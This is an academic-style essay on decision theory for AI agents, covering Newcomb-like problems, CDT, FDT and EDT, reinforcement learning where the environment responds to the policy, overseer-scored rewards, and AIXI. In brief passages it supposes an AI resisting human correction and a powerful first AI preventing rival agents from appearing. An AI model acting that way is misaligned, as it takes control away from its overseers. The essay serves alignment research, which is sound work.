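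In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that problems like Newcomb's practically never arise in a world like ours. He grants that blackmail and prisoner's dilemmas with similar players are arguably common, and were throughout human evolution. For those cases, he proposes a CDT agent that has pride or cares about its twin. Suppose each twin values the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and defecting 3 + 0 = 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. A CDT agent with these values therefore cooperates whatever it believes about its twin.

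This would also work against retro blackmail if the programmers had given the agent enough pride from the start to make it refuse, since the researcher would find the pride in the original code. But a CDT agent without that pride wouldn't give it to itself once the researcher had the code, for the same reason that it wouldn't adopt a new decision rule. Schwarz's proposal therefore reduces the need for a different decision theory, but the programmers still have to foresee the problem.

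Bargaining may be a more common source of losses. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A CDT responder accepts 1 dollar because that is better than nothing. Arbital argues that an agent that chooses as if setting the output of its algorithm would get 9 dollars when playing a CDT agent whose code it knows, whichever of them proposes. As the responder, it refuses anything less than 9 dollars, and the CDT proposer foresees this and offers 9.

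Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent couldn't escape this by rewriting itself. The opponent could work out what kind of successor a CDT agent would build, and commit to refusing low offers from that successor too. The CDT agent would believe that its choice of successor doesn't affect this commitment, so it would build one that gives in.

This argument has at least two problems. The successor might be able to hide its origins, and if the CDT agent were the first very powerful AI, it might prevent any such opponent from appearing. In the second case, its decision theory would matter less for bargaining, but how it makes decisions would still be a concern because it would have enormous power.

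### Does theory have to come before practice?

Soares and Fallenstein use the failure of self-correction in a wider argument about very capable AI:

1. Such a system will meet situations that its programmers neither tested nor imagined.
2. To be confident that it will decide well in those situations, they need to understand why its procedure makes good decisions, and therefore what a good decision is.
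3. They can't rely on the system to supply the definition later, because it may correct itself towards the wrong target.
4. So they should work out the theory before they build the system.

For the first premise, Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm searched for a circuit that oscillates. In a simulation it would have found one, but on a real circuit board it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. This is good evidence that success in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. It doesn't show that a definition of ideal choice would have helped, since the experimenters already knew what an oscillator was.

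The second premise is more doubtful. Critics who work on machine learning object that systems such as AlphaGo, the Go program, don't run an explicit rule like CDT or UDT, and that ordinary machine-learning theory explains them better. Developers may also prefer not to specify such a rule. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave, the company generally favours cultivating good judgment over teaching "clear rules and decision procedures". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) can reply that a theory may be useful even if it isn't written into a system's code. Probability theory, for example, helps people understand systems that learn to predict, even those that never apply Bayes' theorem explicitly.

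This reply works better for probability theory, which has definite axioms, than for FDT, which has no general account of what would follow if a function gave a different output. An engineer can't check how closely a system approximates an ideal that nobody has defined. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that no satisfactory account may exist.

They point out that CDT has gaps too. It treats the agent's action as one node in a causal graph, but a real machine's action comes from many transistors. Suppose some actions take more computation to choose than others, and too much computation makes the machine overheat. A graph that leaves out the transistors might miss the overheating. So falling back on CDT wouldn't remove the need for theory, although engineers may be able to handle overheating without settling what a decision is.

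Even with a complete definition of ideal choice, programmers would still need to show that a particular trained system comes close to the ideal in unfamiliar situations, and the theory doesn't explain how to do that. It seems right that such a theory would help them say what they were checking for, but the premise that they need one before they can have any confidence at all seems too strong.

### Leaving the decision to later reasoning

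The third premise applies to an agent that judges new decision theories by its own current rule. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an indirect approach, in which the agent works out which theory humans would have wanted with more time to think. They object that the programmers would first have to trust the agent to answer that question well, and that present knowledge of decision theory might not be enough even for this.

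Retro blackmail is a weaker objection to the indirect approach. Suppose the original code tells the agent to adopt whatever theory humans would endorse after long reflection, and that theory says to refuse to pay. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he has no reason to release the virus. This defense works only if the agent would figure out which theory humans would endorse before it had to decide whether to pay.

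A more general argument for delegation is persuasive if trust is all or nothing. On this argument, programmers who trust an agent's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and programmers who don't trust its decisions have a problem whether or not it replaces itself. But programmers can trust a CDT agent to run a factory and still expect it to choose badly when someone has its original code.

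Yudkowsky has long doubted that people should give an AI philosophical questions that they can't answer themselves. The difficulty is usually that nobody knows which calculation would give the right answer, rather than that a known calculation would take too long. He has nevertheless suggested that a CDT agent might be good enough for a first, limited task if it can't freely modify itself and thinks only about a narrow range of things. Its designers would still need to understand better decision theories to know which restrictions it needs.

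Dai is more sympathetic to having an AI do the philosophy. He would rather use large amounts of computing power to look for flaws in decision theories than to act on any particular one. But he worries that the AI could do the philosophy badly. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long, giving that agent a reason to commit first to a deal that favours itself. Delegation is therefore safest if the AI can put off such commitments, but an opponent may not give it the time.

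### What the research is for

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a target that practical methods could approximate. MIRI researchers later put less weight on such a target, saying they were not trying to make AI systems follow a formal decision theory and didn't mind if good reasoning arose without one. They took the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT as signs that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, and compared their work to learning about gravity before building a rocket. *Embedded Agency* similarly separates the engineering problem of building a learning agent from the problem of "figuring out what it even means" to build one.

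This aim is easier to defend against the objection that trained systems don't run explicit rules. It is also harder to test, because it's unclear how much less confused a developer needs to be, or which mistakes the research would prevent. The analogy with gravity holds only if there is a compact theory to find.

By 2025, Demski and colleagues were describing the purpose of this work in terms of trust. In their sense, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other given the chance. They want to know when an AI would preserve its own safety properties, when humans could justifiably trust an AI, and when an AI would let humans correct it without interfering. These aims make reflective stability central to the work, but they also show why stability alone is not enough, since an AI that would never change itself might resist correction by anyone else.

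Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* (2026), argues that the most important improvement to Claude's constitution would be an explicit discussion of FDT, which he considers correct despite its open problems. He also thinks Anthropic should follow FDT in its dealings with Claude, since Claude can observe how the company behaves and respond accordingly. Claude could learn from such a discussion why an agent might refuse blackmail or cooperate with its copies, but not which other systems compute the same function as it does, because that problem is still open.

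## Reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the policy

Most learning systems contain no explicit decision theory, so we can't look in their code to see how they will act in Newcomb's problem. Training may still lead them to act as one of the theories recommends. Which theory depends largely on whether the learner assigns values to actions or to whole policies, and on how well the environment can predict its next choice.

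### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a self-driving car that should arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The car will probably have fewer accidents on careful days and lose only a little time, so its developers conclude that it should always drive carefully.

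But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that the cars rarely take risks. Some drivers cut in front of them or refuse to give way, as people have reportedly done to real self-driving cars. The careful cars then take much longer to arrive than they did in the test and lose some of their extra safety. The test missed these losses because it measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, before the cars were known for it.

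To model such cases, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process (NDP). This is a Markov decision process in which the transition probabilities and rewards can also depend on the agent's policy:

$$P(s' \mid s, a, \pi), \qquad R(s, a, s', \pi)$$

An NDP thus formalizes a policy-dependent environment. Both functions are defined even for actions that $\pi$ never takes, so the model specifies what would happen if the agent took one. The environment can also respond to the policy in any way. Game theory usually assumes that the other players choose their best responses, but real drivers may have only a crude idea of how a self-driving car works.

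Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes only box 2, but can't foresee how the agent's random choice will turn out. It puts 10 in box 2 with probability $p$, and box 1 always contains 5. Taking one box therefore pays $10p$ on average, and taking both pays $5 + 10p$. The policy as a whole earns

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p$$

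| $p$ | One box | Both boxes | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is never to take both boxes, even though taking both is the better action in every row. Bell and colleagues compare taking both boxes to driving in a way that lets other people cut in at no risk to themselves.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure if the twin draws its action separately from the same policy. If $p$ is now the probability of cooperating, the payoffs used earlier give an expected payoff of $2p$ for cooperating, $1 + 2p$ for defecting, and $1 + p$ for the policy overall.

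### Why value learners end up with ratifiable policies

Value learners, such as Q-learning agents, choose actions based on estimates of each action's value. In an NDP, the true value $q_\pi(s,a)$ changes whenever the policy does, so the agent is estimating a quantity that changes as it learns.

A policy is strongly ratifiable if it is ratifiable in the earlier sense, meaning that each action it takes is best given the policy. A policy is weakly ratifiable if the actions it takes all have the same value, even if some action it never takes would be better.

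Bell and colleagues prove that a value learner can settle only on a strongly ratifiable policy, under two conditions. First, the learner must become greedy, meaning that the probability of taking an action with the highest estimate approaches 1. Second, if its policy settles, its estimates must approach the true values for that policy. To see why, suppose the learner settled on a policy that keeps taking action $a$ although action $b$ has a higher value. Its estimates approach the true values, so from some point on it ranks $b$ above $a$. Because the learner becomes greedy, its probability of taking $a$ then approaches 0, which contradicts the assumption that it settled on a policy that keeps taking $a$.

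The second condition holds for Q-learning in any continuous NDP, as long as the agent keeps exploring and its step sizes shrink suitably. An NDP is continuous if a small change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly. In the Newcomb bandit, a problem with one state, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A value learner that settles on this policy earns 5, half of what it could have earned. A value learner also learns to defect against its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

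This is close to what CDT recommends, and for a similar reason. The learner compares actions while its policy stays almost the same, so the predictor's information also stays almost the same.

If the agent stops exploring too soon, its estimates for the actions it has given up may stay wrong, and the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including taking one box. An agent could therefore keep getting the 10 because it gave up on two-boxing before learning how much reward two-boxing gives. This would be luck, since a different early mistake could just as easily have left it with a bad policy.

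Sometimes the best policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. In another of their examples, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability $p$. The first action pays $1 - 100(p - 1/2)^2$ and the second pays 1 less. The best policy has $p = 0.505$ and earns about 0.50. But because the first action always pays more than the second, a value learner that settles on a policy will take the first action every time and earn −24.

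Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof maps each policy $\pi$ to the set of policies that take only the actions with the highest values under $\pi$. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, and such a policy is strongly ratifiable.

If the environment's response to the policy isn't continuous, there may be no ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows it. Suppose Death always waits in the city that the traveler is more likely to choose, and in Aleppo if the odds are even. Under any policy, the other city is safe, so the traveler would do better to go there every time. But Death would predict that change too and wait there instead. Bell and colleagues expect most real cases to be continuous, because a predictor would usually have to estimate the agent's probabilities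 by running its code many times.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may fail to find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In one version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the probability with which the traveler picks each city and picks his own city with the same probabilities. Surviving is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average and is also the best policy.

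An epsilon-greedy agent can't toss a fair coin, because at any moment it strongly favors one city. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it goes to its preferred city 99% of the time, Death is almost always there too, and it averages only about 0.2. It then learns that the other city is safer and switches, and Death switches too. Over many rounds the agent may spend half its time in each city, as the coin-tosser does, but this doesn't help because Death knows its current policy in every round.

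A softmax agent has a better chance because it can mix its actions. Bell and colleagues tested one on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability $q$, Aleppo pays $10 - 5q$ and Damascus pays $10q$. The two payoffs are equal, at about 6.67, when $q = 2/3$, which is again both the ratifiable policy and the best one.

They lowered the temperature with the number of rounds $n$ as $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means faster cooling. For each cooling rate they did at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds, and 510,000 runs for each of the rates they examined most closely. They counted a run as successful if the agent's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, since an agent that always flees there gets 5. The agent reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had a kink at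 $\alpha = 0.5$, which they checked with the extra runs but did not explain. One possible reason is that the random error in an average of $n$ results shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, so with faster cooling the agent comes to base its choices on differences that are only noise.

Even when the policy never settles, the share of time the agent spends on each action may settle. For learners that become greedy in one-state problems, Bell and colleagues prove that if these shares settle, every action whose share stays above zero must give the same reward when the agent always takes it. In the asymmetric problem, always going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 and always staying in Damascus gives 0, so a greedy learner's time can't settle into a split between the two. If the learner never stops exploring but does so less and less, and its shares settle, it ends up going to Aleppo almost every time. Its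 average reward is then about 5 per round, while the best mixture would give 6.67.

Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax agent settle on a policy, as Bell and colleagues show with the Repellor Problem. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and the reward for each equals the probability that the agent takes the next one. If the agent mostly takes action 2, action 1 has the highest reward, then action 3, then action 2 again. The only ratifiable policy is to take all three equally often. But near this policy, each action also earns a bonus proportional to its own probability, so any small imbalance grows. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent that cools slowly and explores forever almost surely never settles in this problem.

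That problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues suspect that agents also fail to settle in a more natural game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses its move with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock is one of the best policies, because every round is then a draw. It isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent that always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, which averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. Neither a softmax agent nor an epsilon-greedy agent settled in five runs each. The epsilon-greedy agent kept switching between actions and stayed with each one for longer and longer. Ten runs are weak evidence that agents would never settle, and Bell and colleagues present this as a conjecture. An agent that did settle would be no better off, because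 it would settle on the ratifiable policy, which does worse than always playing the same action.

### What the policy gradient leaves out

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to later work. These methods adjust the policy directly, so one might expect them to do better in the Newcomb bandit. The following is a calculation, not an experiment, that applies the usual update rule to that problem.

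Let the policy have one parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. Then $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$. The gradient of $\log \pi$ is $1 - p$ for taking one box and $-p$ for taking both. The usual estimator multiplies these by the rewards, so on average it gives

$$p(1-p)\cdot 10p \;-\; (1-p)\,p\,(5 + 10p) = -5p(1-p)$$

The policy earns $5 + 5p$, so the true slope is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}(5 + 5p) = +5p(1-p)$$

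On average, the estimator has the same magnitude as the true slope but the opposite sign. At $p = 0.5$, it averages −1.25 when the slope is +1.25. An agent that starts by taking one box 99% of the time will still drift towards taking both, though slowly at first. Many implementations subtract a constant baseline from the rewards to reduce noise, but this doesn't change the estimator's average.

The missing amount is $10p(1-p)$. Raising $p$ makes the predictor more likely to fill box 2, which raises the payoff of both actions, but the derivation of the usual formula treats the rewards for each action as fixed. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive the full formula for environments that respond to the policy:

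$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( A_t\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_\theta \log P_{\pi_\theta}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big) + \nabla_\theta r_{\pi_\theta}(s_t, a_t)\Big)\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage, the action's value minus the average value of the state. The usual estimator keeps only the first of the three gradients. The second describes how the transitions change with the policy, and the third describes how the rewards change with it. In the Newcomb bandit, the third gradient equals the missing $10p(1-p)$.

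The usual estimator still leads to the best policy in some problems. In the asymmetric Death problem, it averages $q(1-q)(10 - 15q)$, which is half the true slope. Both are zero at $q = 2/3$ and point towards it from either side, so the learner finds the best mixture. The success of an ordinary policy-gradient learner, like that of a value learner, therefore depends on whether the best policy is ratifiable. The same applies to the group-based methods that developers use to train language models, because they use versions of the same estimator.

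An experiment with standard algorithms supports this. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, studies environments that can run copies of the agent to find out what it would do. In their "Tempting Button", the agent sees a button in a quarter of rounds and gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. In the other rounds there is no button, and the agent gets −1 if it would have pressed a button, and 1 if it wouldn't have. An agent that always presses averages −0.5 per round, and one that never presses averages +0.5.

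Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning averaged −0.45 and DQN, a version of it that uses a neural network, averaged −0.47. Two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.50 and −0.24. An agent that presses with probability $p$ averages $0.5 - p$, so even PPO's result corresponds to pressing about 74% of the time. PPO may have been slower than the others to learn to press. All four learned from the reward that followed each press, and nothing connected the losses in the empty rooms to pressing.

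### Probabilities or the random seed

These results depend on the predictor knowing the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take. A program usually makes its random choices with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes all its numbers from a starting value called the seed. A predictor that has the code can work out only the probabilities unless it also has the seed, which lets it predict the action. Alexander and colleagues describe agents that read their random numbers from a shared list, so that a copy with the same training always acts exactly as the original does.

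Suppose the predictor in the Newcomb bandit has the seed. Taking one box now always pays 10, and taking both always pays 5. The policy still earns $10p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 5p$ on average, but the usual policy-gradient estimator now averages $+5p(1-p)$, so the learner comes to take one box. In the earlier version it came to take both boxes, even though every policy earns the same in either version. The results differ because the learner can learn only from how rewards vary with its individual actions.

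In intermediate cases, the predictor has the seed with probability $s$ and otherwise knows only $p$. Taking one box then yields $10s - 5$ more than taking both, whatever $p$ is, so the learner takes one box if $s$ is above one half. Bell and colleagues think that a predictor without the seed is the more realistic case for AI. This seems right for an outsider who has obtained a program's code, but a developer who reruns a saved copy can easily reuse the seed.

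When the prediction matches the action with some fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary bandit and standard learning theory applies. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) simulated such a case in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. An underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak while another party it can't contact faces the same decision. The payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma above, with 4 subtracted from each and the result multiplied by 1,000.

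SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, learned to repair when the prediction was accurate enough and not to repair when it was poor, in results averaged across 50 runs of 10,000 rounds each. It chose more or less at random near an accuracy of 0.75, where EDT switches from defection to cooperation. With this kind of predictor, a value learner thus ends up doing what EDT recommends, although the same type of algorithm learns to take both boxes in the Newcomb bandit.

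A traveler facing Death does worse if the predictor has the random seed, because tossing a coin gives no protection. In the symmetric version, every policy then earns nothing.

### Learners that score whole policies

A learner can avoid the problem with the Newcomb bandit by assigning values to policies instead of actions. For example, it could try each of the eleven policies $p = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$ for a thousand rounds and keep the one that earned the most. The policies' average earnings per round will be close to $5 + 5p$, so it will choose $p = 1$ and take one box from then on.

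This comparison can happen through evolution, without any individual learning. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) models a population in which predictors meet people whose type they can observe. People of one type account for their own predictability when calculating expected utility and take one box, while people of the other type ignore it and take both. When types are predictable, evolution favors the one-boxers. Albert and Heiner stress that this result requires no unusual assumption about causes, since a person's type affects both the choice and the prediction.

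Oesterheld (2018) shows in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that an agent comes to act as EDT recommends if it repeats whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. Value learners also repeat what was followed by high rewards, but they take both boxes because they compare different records.

Suppose half the records of the Newcomb bandit come from agents that take one box with probability $p = 0.9$, and half from agents with $p = 0.1$. Taking one box paid 9 in the first group and 1 in the second, and taking both paid 5 more in each group. But the first group did most of the one-boxing, so across all the records one-boxing paid an average of $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 8.2$, and two-boxing paid $0.1 \times 14 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.8$. An agent that chooses the action with the higher average in the combined records therefore takes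 one box.

Bamberger objected to this kind of comparison in his letter about Newcomb's problem. An agent that learns from its own recent rounds makes the comparison he wanted, because all its records come from nearly the same policy. EDT also recommends that such an agent take both boxes if it knows its own $p$, because its action then gives it no further evidence about the box.

Success at scoring policies isn't evidence for EDT over CDT or UDT, either. The learner adopts a policy before the predictor examines it, and at that point all three theories recommend $p = 1$.

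Scoring whole policies is also slow. A problem with ten states and two actions has 20 action values but 1,024 deterministic policies, and a learner may need many rounds to score one policy. Training a network to estimate a policy's return from a description of the policy would be faster, and some researchers have tried this in ordinary environments. Bell and colleagues think this could in principle avoid the failures of value learners, but that it remains to be seen whether it is practical. Aryal and colleagues take these failures as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and they do so with learners that plan for the worst case.

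### Stable policies and optimal policies

Other researchers have had practical reasons to study environments that respond to the learner, and they usually don't mention Newcomb's problem. They call a prediction or policy performative if using it changes the data that the system later learns from. For example, how a bank scores credit affects what applicants report about themselves.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes two aims, performative stability and performative optimality. Let $V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$ be the value of following policy $\pi'$ in the environment that policy $\pi$ brings about. A policy $\pi$ is stable if no $\pi'$ has a $V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$ higher than $V_{\pi}^{\pi}$, and optimal if no $\pi'$ has a $V_{\pi'}^{\pi'}$ higher than $V_{\pi}^{\pi}$. A policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state is performatively stable.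 In the Newcomb bandit, always taking both boxes is stable and always taking one is optimal.

Game theorists draw a similar distinction. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. A car company that publishes how its cars drive is a leader, and other drivers are its followers. The optimal policy is the leader's best commitment. A stable policy is one the leader would not want to change if the followers' behavior were fixed. It resembles an ordinary equilibrium, and a leader who uses it gives up the advantage of moving first. Mandal and colleagues note that computing the best commitment is NP-hard in games with many states, so no efficient general method is known.

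They concentrate on stability because a common practice, repeated retraining, can lead to a stable policy. The developer deploys a policy, measures how the environment now behaves, computes the best policy for that environment and deploys that one. A model-based learner does something similar when it plans with a model fitted to recent data. In the Newcomb bandit, the first such update leads to taking both boxes.

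Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a penalty for concentrating too much on a few states and actions. However, their theorem requires a very large penalty. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the penalty's weight must be about two million, so it would matter far more than the reward. Retraining may well converge under milder conditions, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

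Without smoothness, retraining can cycle instead of converging. Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* in which a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half, and 1 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 and is as wrong as possible every time. No single prediction is stable. Outcomes can jump like this in practice when people act on a threshold. In Wisconsin, schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and students just below it are much more likely to graduate than those just above.

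Farina and Perdomo prove that a learner can always achieve stability if it may choose at random among several models. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model judged on the same data. The collection of models that such an algorithm produces over time is stable on average, however the population responds. In the example, a learner that predicts the average of all past outcomes stays close to one half, so its squared error is about 0.25, compared with 1 for the model that retrains on only the latest outcome. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that a single stable model can replace the collection when the population responds smoothly and weakly enough.

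This is good news for a developer who fears runaway feedback, but it doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where minimizing regret still means taking both boxes.

The guarantee also weakens when actions affect later states. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a learner can always reach local stability, meaning that no small change to its policies would improve them in the environments they bring about. But Mandal also constructs a chain of states in which a locally stable collection of policies exists and every collection is far from globally stable. The local test weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, so it can miss an improvement that depends on states they rarely reach.

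Mandal assumes that the learner draws one policy at the start of each episode and that the environment responds to that policy. The results would not apply if the environment responded to the probability of drawing each policy. The earlier question about the seed arises again here, with a random choice between policies rather than actions. A traveler who tosses a coin to choose between "always Damascus" and "always Aleppo" escapes Death half the time if Death knows only the odds, but never if Death sees which policy was drawn.

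Some recent work aims at optimal policies instead, including *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the full gradient formula of Basu and colleagues. Basu and colleagues tested an algorithm based on their formula in a small grid world, with 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations. It reached an average return of about 18. Mandal and colleagues' retraining method barely changed its policy between iterations, and its return stayed near 0.

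The result shows how much a learner can lose by aiming for stability. But the theoretical guarantee is weak, since it allows a shortfall of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same order as the largest possible return. To use the formula, the learner must also know how rewards and transitions change with its parameters. Data from a single policy don't contain this information, so the learner needs either a model of the response or data from several policies. Data from several policies don't exist if the predictor has only encountered one version of the agent.

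Policies also tend to stabilize when several agents learn at once. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* that agents independently using ordinary policy gradients approach a stable equilibrium in a class of games where the players' incentives are aligned in a certain way. The equilibrium is only approximate, and it may not be good for any of the players.

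### When an overseer gives the reward

In all these cases the reward comes directly from the environment. In practice, an overseer, either a person or another program, often scores what the agent did. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory such a system follows. The overseer's score estimates how much utility the action achieved, and the overseer can calculate it as EDT or as CDT would. The agent then tries to maximize its expected score, and it can also reason in either way.

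Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the money afterwards, she assigns the same reward whether she uses EDT or CDT, because she no longer has to estimate the payoff from the action. An EDT agent then takes one box and a CDT agent takes both, so the agent's own decision theory determines its choice.

Now suppose the overseer never sees the money and scores only the action. Before she learns what the agent did, she assigns probability $q$ to box 2 having been full.

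| Overseer | Score for one box | Score for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| CDT | 1,000,000$q$ | 1,000,000$q$ + 1,000 |

The agent's action causes its score, so EDT and CDT agents agree about which action will score higher. In this case the overseer's decision theory determines the choice, and both agents take one box if the overseer uses EDT and two boxes if it uses CDT.

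Oesterheld proves this for every combination of theories. The proof mainly uses the law of total expectation, which implies that nobody can expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. When predicting its score, an agent can therefore ignore whatever else the overseer may know.

CDT and EDT disagree about how to choose, but once the agent has acted, they agree about what to believe. If the agent takes only box 2, a CDT overseer who scores the action alone should believe that the box probably contained the million. If her scores honestly reflect this belief, they will train the agent to take only box 2, which she considers a mistake. To train it to take both boxes, she has to give scores she knows are poor estimates of what the agent earned.

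Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's judgment to govern the agent's choices should have her assign the score before she sees any results. The scores will then be less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. If she looks at both the action and the results, the designers must ensure that she and the agent reason the same way.

His analysis covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and a decision theory, and leaves open which theory actual learning algorithms follow. Bell and colleagues partly answer this question for rewards that depend on what happened. A value learner that converges takes both boxes if the predictor knows only its action probabilities, and one box if the predictor reliably foresees its actions. When the overseer instead scores actions by a fixed rule, without looking at the results, the learner faces an ordinary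 bandit problem. Q-learning or a policy gradient will then find whichever action she scores higher, and the predictor affects what the agent learns only through her beliefs about the predictor.

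## Ideal Bayesian agents that predict their own actions

Q-learning and policy gradients adjust to past rewards without modeling what other agents know about the learner. An ideal Bayesian agent instead assigns a probability to every hypothesis about how its world works and plans with the resulting predictions. In principle, it could model a predictor or a copy of itself in full detail. But the usual version considers only hypotheses about the world outside the agent, so it leaves out what the agent has in common with its copies and predictors.

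### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an ideal learner for any environment that a program can simulate. At each step AIXI takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives a probability for the next percept after a history $h$ and an action $a$. AIXI predicts with a weighted average of all its hypotheses:

$$\xi(e \mid h,a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h,a)$$

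Each hypothesis $\nu$ starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI. If the true environment is one of its hypotheses, $\nu$, then its expected total prediction error along the path it actually takes is at most $K(\nu)$ bits.

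Each of AIXI's hypotheses takes the action $a$ as an input that nothing in the modeled world produces. *Embedded Agency* describes this as treating the agent as if it acted on its environment from the outside. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which the process that chooses its action also runs somewhere else.

AIXI would not necessarily defect against a copy. Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google consider a related case in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Under one hypothesis, the agent's action causes the other player to act the same way in the same round. An agent that believed this would cooperate to make the other player cooperate. Under another hypothesis, the other player follows a fixed rule of its own. An agent that believed this and cared only about the current round would defect. If the two players always act alike, both hypotheses can fit everything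 the agent sees. What AIXI does with copies and predictors may therefore depend on how much weight its prior gives to hypotheses that wrongly describe a correlation as causal.

### EDT and CDT for a sequence of choices

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) drops the assumption that actions come from outside the agent's model. The model $\mu$ includes a hidden state $s$, such as the contents of box 2, and also assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions, so an action can be evidence about $s$.

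An action-evidential agent and a causal agent predict the next percept in almost the same way:

$$\text{action-evidential: } \sum_s \mu(s \mid h,a)\,\mu(e \mid s,h,a)$$

$$\text{causal: } \sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\mu(e \mid s,h,a)$$

The evidential and causal agents both learn from past actions, but only the evidential agent updates its belief about $s$ on the action it is considering. A third agent, the policy-evidential agent, conditions on everything it plans to do for the rest of its life. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory has no separate policy version, because intervening on a later action gives no evidence about anything earlier.

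In one of their examples, the agent may look into box 2 before it makes its choice in Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. The three theories value the main plans as follows, in dollars:

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
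| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks. Both evidential agents refuse to look, although looking is free. The policy-evidential agent would accept the plan in the first row, but it knows it would abandon that plan after seeing what was in the box. An updateless agent could look and still take one box.

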